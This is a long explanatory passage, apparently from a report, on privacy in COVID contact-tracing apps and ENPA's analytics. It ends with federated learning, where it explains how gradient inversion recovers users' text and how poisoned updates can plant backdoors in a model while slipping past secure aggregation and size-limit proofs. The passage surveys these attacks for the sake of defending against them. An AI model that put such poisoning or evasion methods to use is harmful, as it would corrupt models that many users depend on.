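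The companies' power was also hard to miss. Within ten weeks of their announcement, the French minister, the British health secretary and a representative of the Latvian government had all complained in public. The Latvian described a "Silicon Valley-built brick wall". Privacy seems to have made the companies' power hard to oppose rather than hard to see, because a government that objected, as France did, looked as if it wanted to spy on people.

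### Did the companies block useful data?

The law professors Bambauer and Ray (2020), in *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible*, attack the companies from another direction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A warning helps only if it gives people a reasonable idea of their risk, and Bluetooth alone, which cannot detect the setting, is a poor guide.
2. Location data would correct some of the errors, because Bluetooth and satellite positioning go wrong in different ways.
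3. Governments can control the risk to privacy by limiting who sees the data, what they use it for, and how long they keep it.
4. Apple and Google nevertheless banned the data, even for users who wanted to share it.

They conclude that the companies all but forced health authorities to build ineffective apps.

The fourth premise is true, but the police access to Singapore's data seems to weaken the third. In a shorter statement, Bambauer and Ray call for "strong and verifiable restrictions", and in the longer paper they want Congress to pass them before the next epidemic. A law would be better than a minister's assurance, but a later Congress could still loosen it.

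The second premise is plausible, but nobody tested it at scale. Bambauer and Ray compare the United States, which had more than 30,000 cases per million people by late 2020, with South Korea, which had about 500. South Korea also used credit card records, security cameras and police visits to people in quarantine, so the comparison cannot show how much location data would add to a voluntary app. Ray concedes that it is an "open question" how well the alternatives would have worked. He had a stake in the answer because he was helping to design an app that would have combined GAEN with location and symptom data.

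Better data would also have fixed only part of the problem. Masel and colleagues list six things that must go right before an app prevents an infection: the first person has the app, the second person has it too, it recognizes the risky contact, the first person is diagnosed promptly, the warning goes out quickly, and the second person acts on it. If each step works 80% of the time, the app reduces transmission by 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each works 40% of the time, the reduction is only 0.4%. Location data mainly helps with recognizing the contact. In *Contact-Tracing Apps*, Landau (2021) replied to Bambauer and Ray that the real problem in the United States was inadequate social and public health infrastructure.

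The companies were one obstacle among several. Bambauer and Ray admit that European law and guidance discouraged collecting extra data, and that the American public distrusted both government and technology firms. South Carolina legislators barred state agencies from using any contact-tracing app after the state had announced one based on GAEN. The evidence supports the narrower complaint that the companies kept health authorities from finding out whether more data would have helped.

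### Protection and dependence

The DP-3T researchers got most of what they wanted from Apple and Google but still objected. They believe a contact-tracing system should be technically incapable of doing anything except warning contacts, because a promise not to misuse data is not enough. Such a system works reliably only inside the phone's operating system, and Apple and Google control nearly all phone operating systems. People therefore gained protection from their governments by depending on these two companies.

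Troncoso and colleagues credit the companies with quickly creating an international standard and paying for much of the engineering. They object that the companies also decided which apps could exist and how they could operate. The group had helped to deploy three of the four apps with delayed warnings, so they had direct experience of the problem. They report that some older iPhones, such as the iPhone 6, got GAEN six months late, after many of their owners had lost interest. They want governments to become better at building software, and they want phones on which the maker of the operating system does not have sole control over how apps reach users, update and send notifications. They cite the provisions on rival app stores in the European Union's Digital Markets Act as a sign of political interest.

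A rival app store would not have solved France's problem, though, because France could already distribute its app to iPhones. The app needed access to Bluetooth while running in the background. If governments had been able to demand that access, Germany might well have launched the centralized app that the DP-3T team opposed. The team wanted Apple and Google to have less power, but in April 2020 Apple's power secured the design the team favored. Without it, the team would have had to win the argument in each country separately.

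### One rule for every government

After the British switch, Google defended GAEN by saying that it and Apple had consulted public health experts around the world and put privacy and security at the center of the design. A stronger defense is that Apple and Google sell phone software under both democratic and repressive governments. If Apple had opened background Bluetooth to a centralized French app, other governments would have asked for the same, and Apple would have had to decide which of them to trust. A single strict rule lets a company avoid that decision and protects people whose own laws do not protect them. Troncoso and colleagues argue similarly that, because the response had to be international, the protocol's designers had to consider how governments might abuse it, particularly during states of emergency.

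Singapore shows that the danger was real even in a country where people trusted the government. It also shows the rule's limits, because Singapore collected its data without GAEN. India did too, and made its app compulsory for smartphone owners who wanted to move freely in public. The companies could refuse to help with a centralized app, but they did not stop these countries from building their own. Their rule had the most effect in countries like Germany and the UK, where many people had iPhones and where courts and parliaments could also have restrained the government. Even there it had some value, because it left no list of contacts for a later government to seize.

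Fear of abusive governments does not explain everything Apple and Google did. They offered American states a ready-made version of GAEN and sent prompts to residents' phones encouraging them to turn it on. When developers pointed out that states with their own apps got no such prompts, Google immediately offered them to those states too, but Apple declined. Masel and colleagues suspect that the companies were protecting their reputations. Doing something about the pandemic earned them goodwill, but doing it effectively would have earned them hardly any more, and a privacy scandal could have damaged their brands. A company with those incentives would have blocked the NHS update even if every government were trustworthy.

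## How could health authorities tell whether the decentralized apps worked?

Nobody can observe an infection an app has prevented, so a health authority has to judge the app by the six steps that lead to prevention, from installing the app to acting on a warning. In *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*, the journal version of their retrospective, Masel, Petrie and colleagues calculate that transmission falls by 26% if every step works 80% of the time, but by only 0.4% if every step works 40% of the time.

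This multiplication treats the steps as independent. In practice, people who install the app tend to have friends who install it too, so the true reduction should be somewhat larger. An authority still needs to know about all six steps, because in the 40% case, raising one step to 80% only doubles the reduction, to 0.8%.

### Which steps the phones hid

Under GAEN, each phone compared the published keys with its own log. The authority could therefore follow events until an infected person uploaded their keys, but could see almost nothing after that.

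| Step | What the authority could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| The infected person has the app | Downloads, and how many diagnosed people entered an upload code | Whether the app was on when they met others |
| The contact has the app | Downloads | Whether the people an infected person met were users |
| The phone judges the encounter risky | Nothing | Encounters, risk estimates, and the number of warnings |
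| The infected person gets a prompt diagnosis | Test dates, from laboratories | Which of the people tested were users, unless they entered a code |
| Warnings go out quickly | When keys reached the server | When phones showed the warnings |
| The contact changes their behavior | Contacts who called a hotline or mentioned the warning when they went for a test | Everyone else |

Health authorities could detect a serious fault from the visible steps alone. Masel and colleagues report that people in Washington State at first claimed only 1.8 upload codes for every 100 cases. In many places, overworked contact tracers had been reading the codes out over the phone. American states began to send them by text message instead, and Washington's ratio rose to 9.6 per 100. Both figures overstate the app's usefulness, because they include codes that arrived too late to be useful and people who installed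 the app only after getting the text.

Behavior is hard to measure under any design. A centralized authority would at least have known whom it had warned, so its tracers could have called them to ask whether they were staying at home. Authorities using GAEN had to rely on surveys, and the results varied widely. In the UK, 11% of people followed the quarantine rules on every recommended day. In Norway, 28% of those without symptoms did so on at least one day, and among app users in the Netherlands the figure was 40%. These surveys did not all measure the same thing, which makes it even harder to choose a compliance rate for a model.

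### What the NHS app sent back

The NHS app for England and Wales ran on GAEN, but it also reported to a central server in two ways. Each active app sent a daily packet of data that included the user's postcode district but nothing that identified the user. The app also sent the server a permission request before it showed a warning, so the NHS could estimate the number of warnings by counting the requests. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that Apple, Google and the UK's data protection regulator approved the app's data collection.

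In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (2021), Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues used these reports to study the app from its launch on September 24, 2020 to the end of that year. They counted about 16.5 million regular users, 28% of the population, and about 1.7 million warnings.

The researchers wanted to know how many of the people warned were infected, but they could not follow anyone from a warning to a test because nothing linked one day's packet to the next. By December, however, the data on positive tests showed whether the phone had recently displayed a warning. The researchers combined the daily number of such tests with the daily number of warnings and the usual delay between the two. They estimated that 6% of the people warned went on to report a positive test, with the true figure probably between 5% and 7%. The figure for close contacts found by human tracers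 was 6.9%, so the phones evidently identified infected people about as well as the tracers did.

To estimate how many cases the app had averted, the team first multiplied five quantities:

1. the number of warnings
2. the share of recipients who were infected
3. the share of their onward infections that a strict quarantine could still prevent by the time the warning arrived
4. how well people actually quarantined
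5. the number of later infections that each of these people would have set off

The estimate was 284,000 cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. The app's data supported the first three quantities fairly well, but the fourth was close to a guess. Compliance in British surveys ranged from 11% to more than 80%, and the team assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of transmission. The range around the estimate comes from varying such assumptions, so it is not a statistical confidence interval.

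The fifth quantity explains how the estimate could be so large. If users had mixed at random with everyone else, both people would have had the app in only about 8% of encounters. But when an epidemic is growing, preventing one infection early also prevents the chain of infections that would have followed.

The team's second method compared neighboring local authorities to see whether those with more app users had fewer cases, and it did not depend on how well people quarantined. Areas with more users tended to be richer and more rural, and their later app use correlated with case numbers even in the months before the app existed. The researchers therefore sorted areas into five groups by their earlier case rates and compared only neighbors in the same group, which removed the earlier correlation. After this adjustment, each extra percentage point of users was associated with 2.3% fewer cases.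 From this, the researchers estimated that the app had averted 594,000 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 317,000 to 914,000.

An accidental experiment gives this result some support. At the end of October 2020, a new version of the app lowered the threshold for a warning, and phones began to show 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user. The first method's estimate of the benefit had to rise, because the method multiplies by the number of warnings. The estimate from the neighbor comparison also rose, by a factor of 2.4, though nothing in that method required it to. However, the confidence intervals before and after the change overlap, and one alternative grouping of the areas even suggested that higher app use was associated with more cases in the first weeks.

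Kendall and colleagues extended the study to the app's first full year and estimated that it averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). They could not repeat the comparison of neighboring areas because, by the spring of 2021, people were traveling more between areas, and immunity from vaccines and past infection made the areas harder to compare. Their estimates therefore come from the multiplication alone, which assumes that a warning led the average user to cut risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant arrived and by 40% afterwards.

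Their most solid finding, which requires fewer assumptions, is that users who had recently received a warning usually had more than three times other users' odds of reporting a positive test. In May 2021, when infections were rare, they had 77 times the odds. This shows that the warnings were informative, but not that people acted on them.

The data had faults that nobody could fully correct. Until mid-December 2020, some packets went missing and others arrived twice. After a software update, the number of active users settled at around 13.5 million, below the earlier figure of 16.5 million. A user who entered positive tests on several days could count as several cases, because the privacy design prevented the server from recognizing that the entries came from the same phone. Some people probably also deleted the app after a warning and before a test, so that it sent no more packets, especially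 in the summer of 2021, when the press was complaining about a "pingdemic".

The evaluators were also close to the operator. Three of Wymant's co-authors belonged to the app's data analytics team, another was the app's lead scientist, and the health department that ran the app helped fund the work. These ties don't make the numbers wrong. The team published its code and some aggregated data, and its paper was peer-reviewed, but a skeptic who wanted to rerun the full analysis had to apply to the government for the data.

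### Switzerland looked outside the app

SwissCovid, the Swiss app, followed the DP-3T design closely and reported much less. For *Performance of the Swiss Digital Contact-Tracing App* (2022), Daniore, Nittas and colleagues had to rely on public counts of upload codes and active users, records from the hotline the app directed people to, and a national survey, covering January 2021 to March 2022.

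| Period | Positive tests that led to a code in the app | Issued codes that people entered | Warned users in the survey who tested positive | Positive tests in the general population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha variant | 9.9% | 64% | 7 of 37 tested | 6.1% |
| Delta variant | 3.9% | 32% | 2 of 7 tested | 12% |
| Omicron variant | 4.6% | 27% | 11 of 27 tested | 41.7% |

The code counts are complete. Between 21% and 24% of people over 15 were active users throughout, so if users caught the virus as often as everyone else, the counts imply that most infected users never triggered a warning. The survey is far too small to be strong evidence. It suggests that a warning was informative during the Alpha wave but almost uninformative during Omicron, when two in five of all tests were positive. The Delta period had only seven results, two of them positive, which is too few to draw a conclusion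 from.

*Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications With Earlier Time* (Ballouz, Menges and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a warning led people to quarantine sooner. The researchers recruited 393 infected people and 261 close contacts in the canton of Zurich in August and September 2020, using the canton's records of positive tests and its manual contact tracing. Among contacts who did not live with the infected person, those warned by the app entered quarantine after a median of two days, compared with three days for the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, education and employment, warned contacts were about 1.5 times as likely as the others to enter quarantine at any given time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.03).

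The app probably did not cause all of this difference. Only 8 of the 43 warned contacts outside the household got the app's warning before a human tracer reached them. Most of the others got it after the tracer's call, so it can hardly have made them act sooner. The study also included only contacts the tracers already knew about, so it could not test the app's main purpose, which was to warn people the tracers could not identify, such as strangers on a train.

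The volunteers were also unusual. About 72% of the contacts used SwissCovid, compared with roughly a fifth of the population. Among infected users who received an upload code, 96% said they had entered it. In the national records for the Alpha period, some months later, that share was 64%. An authority that had only the survey would have thought almost all users were entering their codes.

### How ENPA counts without reading the answers

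Apple and Google responded to the shortage of data with ENPA, an add-on to GAEN that gave health authorities totals. Their *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes the design. Both the health authority and the phone's owner had to opt in. ENPA builds on Prio, a system for adding up private values that two Stanford cryptographers published in 2017.

Suppose the authority wants to know how long warnings take to arrive. Daniel sat beside Mei on the train on Tuesday and got a warning on Saturday. His phone first turns this four-day delay into a list of yes/no marks, called a vector, with one mark for each possible range. If the ranges were 0–2 days, 3–5 days and 6 days or more (an invented example), his vector would be (0, 1, 0).

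Next the phone adds noise through randomized response, an old survey technique for sensitive questions. It flips each mark, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, with a small probability:

P(flip) = 1/(e^ε + 1)

Here ε is the local epsilon, which limits how much the phone's own report can reveal. Apple and Google set it to 8, so the probability is 1/(e^8 + 1), or about 0.000335, which means that roughly one mark in 3,000 is false.

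This is very weak protection on its own. Someone who intercepted Daniel's vector and saw a 1 could be almost certain it was true, since a real 1 is nearly 3,000 times as likely to produce it as a real 0. So the phone never sends the vector in readable form. It splits each mark into two secret shares, numbers that look random separately but add up to the mark.

The sums use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In this small example, they wrap around at 101. For each mark, the phone picks a random number as the first share, then subtracts it from the mark to get the second.

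| Phone | Mark | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Another user's | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| A third user's | 1 | 12 | 90 |
| Sum, wrapping around at 101 | 2 | 28 | 75 |

Each server receives one column of shares and adds it up. The two sums, 28 and 75, total 103, which wraps around to 2, the correct number of phones. Neither server receives anybody's mark. ENPA does the same with a much larger number in place of 101.

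With secret sharing, a modified phone could send shares that add up to 50,000 and ruin the total. Neither server would detect this, because every share looks random. The phone therefore has to attach a range proof, which shows that each mark is 0 or 1 without revealing which.

The proof uses the fact that z(z − 1) = 0 only if z is 0 or 1. The phone constructs a polynomial f whose values at certain agreed points are its marks, and a second polynomial g whose values at the same points are the marks minus one. It multiplies them to get h. If all the marks are valid, h is zero at every one of those points. The phone gives each server shares of the three polynomials, and the servers, treating h as zero at the agreed points, check a single random point r:

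f(r) × g(r) = h(r)

A phone that had sent 50,000 would almost certainly fail, because two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points. The servers learn nothing about the marks from this one check, because the phone also built random values into f and g. But the proof cannot establish that a mark is true, so a modified phone can still report a warning it never showed, though it can change each total by only one.

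In the United States, five organizations ran the system. Apple and Google each collected encrypted reports from their own phones, checked that the reports came from genuine devices, and removed internet addresses and exact upload times, but could not decrypt the shares. One set of shares went to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit, and the other to the National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health. Each added up its shares and sent the sum to MITRE, a research organization that works for the government, which combined the two sums and showed the totals to the health authority.

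The scheme's privacy depends on the two holders of shares not pooling their data. If they did, they would recover every phone's vector with only one mark in 3,000 wrong, although without a name or address attached.

### Why a common event survives the noise and a rare one does not

Suppose one million phones report whether a certain event happened, and it really happened on 1,000 of them. Of the other 999,000 phones, about 335 will report it falsely, so the raw total is about 1,335. The authority knows the probability of a flip and can correct for it:

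z = ((e^ε + 1) × z′ − n)/(e^ε − 1)

Here z′ is the raw total, n is the number of phones, and z is the corrected estimate, which comes out at about 1,000.

The correction removes the average number of false marks, but the actual number varies by chance. Its standard deviation is the square root of n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of phones and p is the probability of a flip. For a million phones, the standard deviation is about 18, and the correction barely changes it. So about 95% of the time, the authority's estimate will fall between 964 and 1,036, which is accurate enough for any decision about a contact-tracing app.

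If the event happened on only 10 phones, the corrected estimate would usually fall between −26 and 46, so the authority could not distinguish the count from zero. The same would be true of a fault in an on-device AI model that affected ten phones in a million, however serious the fault was.

If the event happened on ten phones every day, the authority could add up 100 days of reports and get a total of 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 183. That total would be large enough to distinguish from the noise, but the authority would find out more than three months late, and each additional report from the same phone reveals a little more about its owner.

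### A guarantee that depends on the crowd

Adding reports together also strengthens the privacy guarantee, because nobody can tell from the sum which true or false marks came from whom. The limit that applies to the published total is called the central epsilon, and Apple and Google calculated it for groups of different sizes. There is a small probability that the stated limit might not hold. The table combines their figures for two values of that probability with the noise calculation above.

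| Phones reporting | Expected false marks | Standard deviation of the corrected count | Central epsilon, exception of 1 in 100 | Central epsilon, exception of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 2 | below 7.67 | below 8.00 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 6 | below 0.25 | below 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 335 | 18 | below 0.04 | below 0.19 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,350 | 58 | below 0.01 | below 0.06 |

An epsilon of 0.19 means that one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most about 21%. An epsilon of 8 allows a factor of nearly 3,000, which is hardly a limit. At the stricter level of exception, a crowd of 10,000 phones therefore adds almost nothing to the weak local protection.

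The best check on whether the NHS app worked, the comparison of neighbors in England and Wales, needed the kind of local detail that ENPA protects least well. It used 338 local authorities, with an average of about 40,000 active users each if the later count of 13.5 million is right. Under ENPA, the counts for an area of that size would have been precise, with a standard deviation of about 4. But the privacy guarantee would have fallen somewhere between the first two rows of the table, and it improves steeply from one to the other.

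### What the operators learned

In *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, Geoghegan (2022), who worked at ISRG, describes running one of the two servers that held shares. Engineers can usually debug a data system by finding where its intermediate results stop making sense. They can't do this in ENPA, where "incorrect or corrupted intermediate outputs are deliberately indistinguishable from valid ones". If an engineer could tell a valid share from a corrupted one, the share would be leaking information.

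Testing the whole system required two phones to simulate an exposure, a server to collect the reports, and the two servers that added up shares. These belonged to at least three organizations, which had no common release process or calendar. The engineers also needed versions of the phone software with the random noise switched off, because otherwise they could not predict the right answer. The software they tested end to end therefore differed slightly from the software on people's phones.

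Keeping the two servers separate was hard. ISRG's engineers put them on different commercial clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that nobody could reassemble the shares in one place. A program on Amazon's cloud then had to exchange credentials four times to fetch a file from Google's. Geoghegan warns that a mistake in any of the components involved could undo the cryptography.

Phones also needed a trustworthy way to get the servers' encryption keys. The certificates that protect websites were unsuitable, so Apple certified the keys. In principle, a dishonest Apple could have certified keys of its own and read the reports of phones that accepted them. Relying on Apple added little risk for iPhone owners, who already had to trust it with everything on their phones, but it made the split between two independent servers less complete than the diagram suggests.

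ENPA worked at scale. *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA* (Hankus, 2023), a presentation by MITRE's lead public health informaticist, reports that 16 American jurisdictions and five elsewhere had joined, and that the system had processed 61.9 billion data points. Authorities could see how many phones showed warnings, how long the warnings took, and how close and how long the recorded encounters were. A simulator let them estimate how a different risk threshold would have changed the number of warnings. Researchers at the University of Washington used ENPA data in estimating that their state's app averted 6,240 cases in its first four months.

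The first drawback of GAEN without ENPA listed in the same presentation is "Too much privacy (PHA)", meaning too much for public health authorities. One authority asked for help for "little guys" who lacked the staff to analyze such complex data. MITRE ran eight workshops to teach them.

### Does privacy have to cost effectiveness?

Masel and colleagues argue that with sufficient ingenuity "there may be no need for compromise at all", and that talk of a trade-off does harm because people may conclude that a private app cannot be useful. They also insist that a government must still check whether an app works, even if its design protects privacy. Troncoso and colleagues, of the DP-3T team, are more cautious. They want future apps to include privacy-preserving metrics from the start, but admit that the mechanisms "are hard to integrate in practice". They also point out that researchers showed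 the apps' value with data from outside the apps, as the Zurich study did.

ENPA supports Masel and colleagues' argument for common events that someone has decided in advance to count. A 4% error in the number of warnings is small compared with the uncertainty about quarantine, which changed the NHS estimate by hundreds of thousands of cases. ENPA could even be more informative than a less private system. The NHS researchers had to infer how many warned people later tested positive, because they could not link a phone's packets. The phone itself has a record of both the warning and the test, and can report the combination as a single mark. MITRE's portal included a measure of this kind.

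Other questions do bring the two goals into conflict. No phone records both that Mei infected Daniel and where they were sitting, so learning which encounters spread the virus would require some link between people. Rare events are lost in the noise, and small areas get a weak guarantee. An authority that has a new question mid-epidemic must wait for new software on the phones, which under GAEN meant persuading Apple and Google. Better design may reduce some of these problems, but adding noise inherently hides rare events. With less noise, the authority would have to rely even more on the two servers staying separate.

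The admission by Troncoso and colleagues matters most for timing. The NHS app's daily packet was crude, and users had to trust the server's operator not to misuse it, but health authorities could use it to see within weeks how many people were using the app and roughly how many warnings they were getting. ENPA required much less trust, but it took five organizations to run. Apple and Google published its design in April 2021, almost a year after they released GAEN. By then, the deadly winter wave in which Wymant and colleagues found most of the NHS app's benefit had passed.

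## Can anyone check federated learning when the data and updates are hidden?

ENPA's phones reported yes/no marks, so a range proof could limit a dishonest phone to changing each total by one. In federated learning, each phone sends thousands or millions of numbers, which the server uses to change a model that may be sent to every user. A bad contribution can do more harm than a false mark and is harder to recognize.

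### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google. One of their examples was a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word without sending anyone's messages to a data center. A round of training goes like this:

1. The server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current model. Phones typically volunteer only while they are charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
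2. Each phone splits its own data into small batches. For each batch b, it adjusts the model's parameters w by the rule w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b). The gradient, ∇ℓ, is the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest, so the phone takes a small step of size η the other way. It may go through its data several times.
3. The phone sends back its new parameters or, equivalently, the changes it made. These changes are its update.
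4. The server averages the results and starts the next round with the new model.

The average gives more weight to phones with more data:

w(t+1) = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k(t+1)

Here w_k(t+1) is the result from phone k, n_k is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the total for all the phones in the round. Suppose three phones have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after training, their values for one parameter are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The combined value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. Each phone reports its own n_k, so a phone that reports more examples than it has gets extra weight.

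McMahan and colleagues recommend that the server discard the updates after using them. This is good for privacy, but it leaves a later auditor with only the finished model and no record of the updates that shaped it.

### What an update gives away

An update contains less information than the data behind it, but sometimes not much less. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of keyboard models, many of which have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary. Training changes that parameter only if the user has typed the word, so anyone who can read the update can list the words the user typed by finding the nonzero values.

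Researchers have since learned to reconstruct whole passages. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) use the fact that, for some layers of a language model, the gradient is a combination of the layer's inputs. Their program searches for text whose internal representation fits these combinations. They tested it on Wikipedia passages, using models that included a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Even after they added a little noise to the gradients, the recovered text scored above 70% on a standard measure of how many words match the original.

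Researchers disagree about how much this threatens real systems. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed such attacks, mostly on images, and found them "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". The attacks worked only early in training, and they became much harder when a phone took many training steps before sending anything. Storing the gradients at lower precision was also an effective defense. Kalikman and colleagues' attack still works at lower precision, but it starts from the gradient of a single batch, so taking many training steps on the phone may still offer some protection. But *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists newer attacks that handle large batches or accumulate leaked information over several rounds. A developer who collects raw updates cannot safely promise users that nobody could recover their messages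 from those updates.

### Masks that cancel

The server needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals this sum without revealing any single update. In Bonawitz and colleagues' version, every pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and 3. A and B agree on the mask 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 6.

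| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 7 + 4 | 13 |
| B | 5 | − 7 + 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | − 4 − 6 | −7 |
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The server receives 13, 4 and −7, which reveal only that the updates add up to 10. A real update is a long list of numbers, and the phones mask each one. The arithmetic also wraps around, as it did in ENPA, and the masks cover the whole range, so every number the server receives looks random.

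Phones often lose their connection partway through. If C disappears after the three have agreed on their masks, the server has 13 + 4 = 17, but A's and B's updates add up to only 7. The extra 10 comes from the masks they shared with C. To prepare for this, each phone splits its secrets into shares and gives them to the other phones. If enough phones remain, they can help the server rebuild C's masks.

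This is risky if C's message is only late, because a server that knows C's masks could then work out C's update (−7 + 4 + 6 = 3). Each phone therefore adds an extra mask of its own, not shown in the table. The other phones will help the server remove either a phone's pairwise masks or its extra mask, but never both.

The protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out. With about 1,000 phones and a million numbers per update, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Bonawitz and colleagues analyzed the case of a server that snoops, but they assumed that the phones follow the rules.

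### One bad update

If C submits 300 instead of 3, the server receives 13, 4 and 290, which sum to 307. With real masks, 290 would look no more unusual than any other number, so the server could not tell which phone sent the bad update.

With three phones, the server can detect that 307 is far too high and discard the round, though C can spoil the next one too. In a larger group, a false update may go undetected. If 1,000 phones send updates that average 3.33, one false update of 300 raises the total by about 9%, which could pass for ordinary variation.

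The cause might be a software fault, since phones sometimes send corrupted updates by accident. It might also be poisoning, in which somebody deliberately contributes bad data or updates. Some poisoning makes the model worse for everyone. Other attacks install a backdoor, so the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that secure aggregation lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that the server may have no suitable data for testing the result.

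### Proofs that an update is within bounds

One remedy is to make each phone prove that its update is within a size limit. If the limit in the example were 10, C could not produce a valid proof for 300, and the server would leave C out without learning the updates of A and B.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) does this with encryption in place of pairwise masks. A committee of phones helps the server decrypt only the sum of the updates. Each phone proves that neither any single number in its update nor the update as a whole is too large. The server drops phones whose proofs fail and still gets the sum of the rest, whereas some earlier systems had to abandon the round.

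The time and data required are moderate for very small models. A phone's share of the work, run on an Apple M4 processor for laptops and tablets, took about 1.1 seconds for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for 16,000. Each phone sent between 166 and 660 kilobytes. In simulations, a round with 1,000 phones took 37 to 55 seconds, mostly spent waiting for replies, while the best earlier system with the same protection took at least 203 to 341 seconds.

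Computing time and upload size grow roughly in proportion to the length of the update. A model for recognizing handwritten digits in McMahan and colleagues' 2016 experiments had 1.66 million parameters. At Armadillo's rate, each device would compute for about 25 minutes and upload around 50 megabytes per round. Ma and colleagues exclude large language models because they consider it generally impractical to train them with federated learning.

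A harmful update within the bounds still passes. C can send 10 instead of 3, and the proof will be valid. If 50 phones out of 1,000 did that, they would shift the total by about as much as the single false 300 did. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) explains that limits on size work because poisoned contributions have usually stood out from clean ones. The limits will not stop attackers who learn to make updates that do not stand out.

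A tighter limit would catch more attacks but also affect more honest people. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates stopped nearly all attacks that relied on oversized updates. By definition, one honest update in ten exceeds that limit. Some of these updates probably come from people who write in a minority language or use their phones in unusual ways, and the model may need their data most.

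### Averages that ignore outliers

If the server could read the updates, it could use an average that is less sensitive to extreme values. With updates of 2, 5 and 300, the mean is about 102, but the median is 5. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 5. According to *ByzSFL* (2025), a trimmed mean can tolerate up to half of the phones being malicious.

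But the server cannot calculate a median from a sum. Cryptographers can compute one on encrypted updates, but doing so requires many comparisons, and each comparison is slow because the program must not reveal which number was larger.

Robust averaging also lets the server's operator exclude any participant it likes by treating their update as an outlier. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for outsiders to check these exclusions. Each participant posts a commitment to its update on a public board. The commitment hides the update from the public and prevents the participant from changing it later. The server receives the updates, calculates their mean, and measures how closely each one points in the same direction as the mean. It drops those below a published threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes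 a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these steps on all the committed updates, without revealing any of them.

They tested the filter on three classification tasks with 20 or 30 participants, up to 40% of them malicious. With the filter, six types of attack reduced accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum, a well-known rule that uses the distances between updates. The average loss was only 1.8 points with their earlier filter, but its calculations are impractical to prove. Against the most difficult attack, the new filter classified 91% of participants correctly when 10% were malicious and 81% when 40% were.

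The proofs took minutes to generate and check, and needed hundreds of megabytes of storage. Lesaignoux and colleagues think hospitals training a medical model together could accept this, since collecting the scans takes far longer. The proofs would be poorly suited to training across millions of phones.

In this design the server reads every update, so users lose the protection that secure aggregation gave them. Lesaignoux and colleagues chose not to address that problem. The published proof also hides which participants the server rejected and how many, because attackers could use that information to adjust their updates until the server accepts them. As a result, the server could reject updates from a hospital with unusual patients in every round without the hospital ever knowing.

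Trusted hardware might ease the conflict. *zkFL-Health* (2025) reports that hospitals and regulators increasingly require a verifiable audit trail. It proposes to process the updates inside a trusted execution environment, which the operator cannot read, and to publish a proof that the aggregation was correct. Software inside such an environment can compare individual updates, so it could also apply a median or a filter. But users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer to keep their updates secret.

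### Testing the finished model

The developer can test the updated model without inspecting the updates. If the model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples drops after a round, the developer can go back to the previous version. This works with secure aggregation and doesn't reduce users' privacy. It catches general damage, but testers will find a backdoor only if they happen to use its trigger. The developer's examples may also differ from what people write on their phones, which was the reason for using federated learning.

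The phones can test the model on their own data instead, although even a score can reveal something about the person. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) has each device prove that the model's error on its local data is below a set threshold, without revealing the error. The paper tests this with small models that recognize handwritten digits and physical activities. However, a model that got slightly worse for everyone could still pass on every device, and a failure does not show what went wrong.

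### Debugging data that nobody may read

When a model goes wrong, engineers usually start by looking at examples of its mistakes. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019), also from Google, lists six tasks for which engineers normally read data, including checking that the data look sensible, studying errors, labeling examples and looking for bias. It proposes using federated learning to train another model that generates artificial examples resembling the private ones, so that engineers can read those instead.

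A generative model can memorize and repeat its training data, so the model was trained with differential privacy. Each phone shrank any update above a maximum size, and the server added random noise to the average of the updates.

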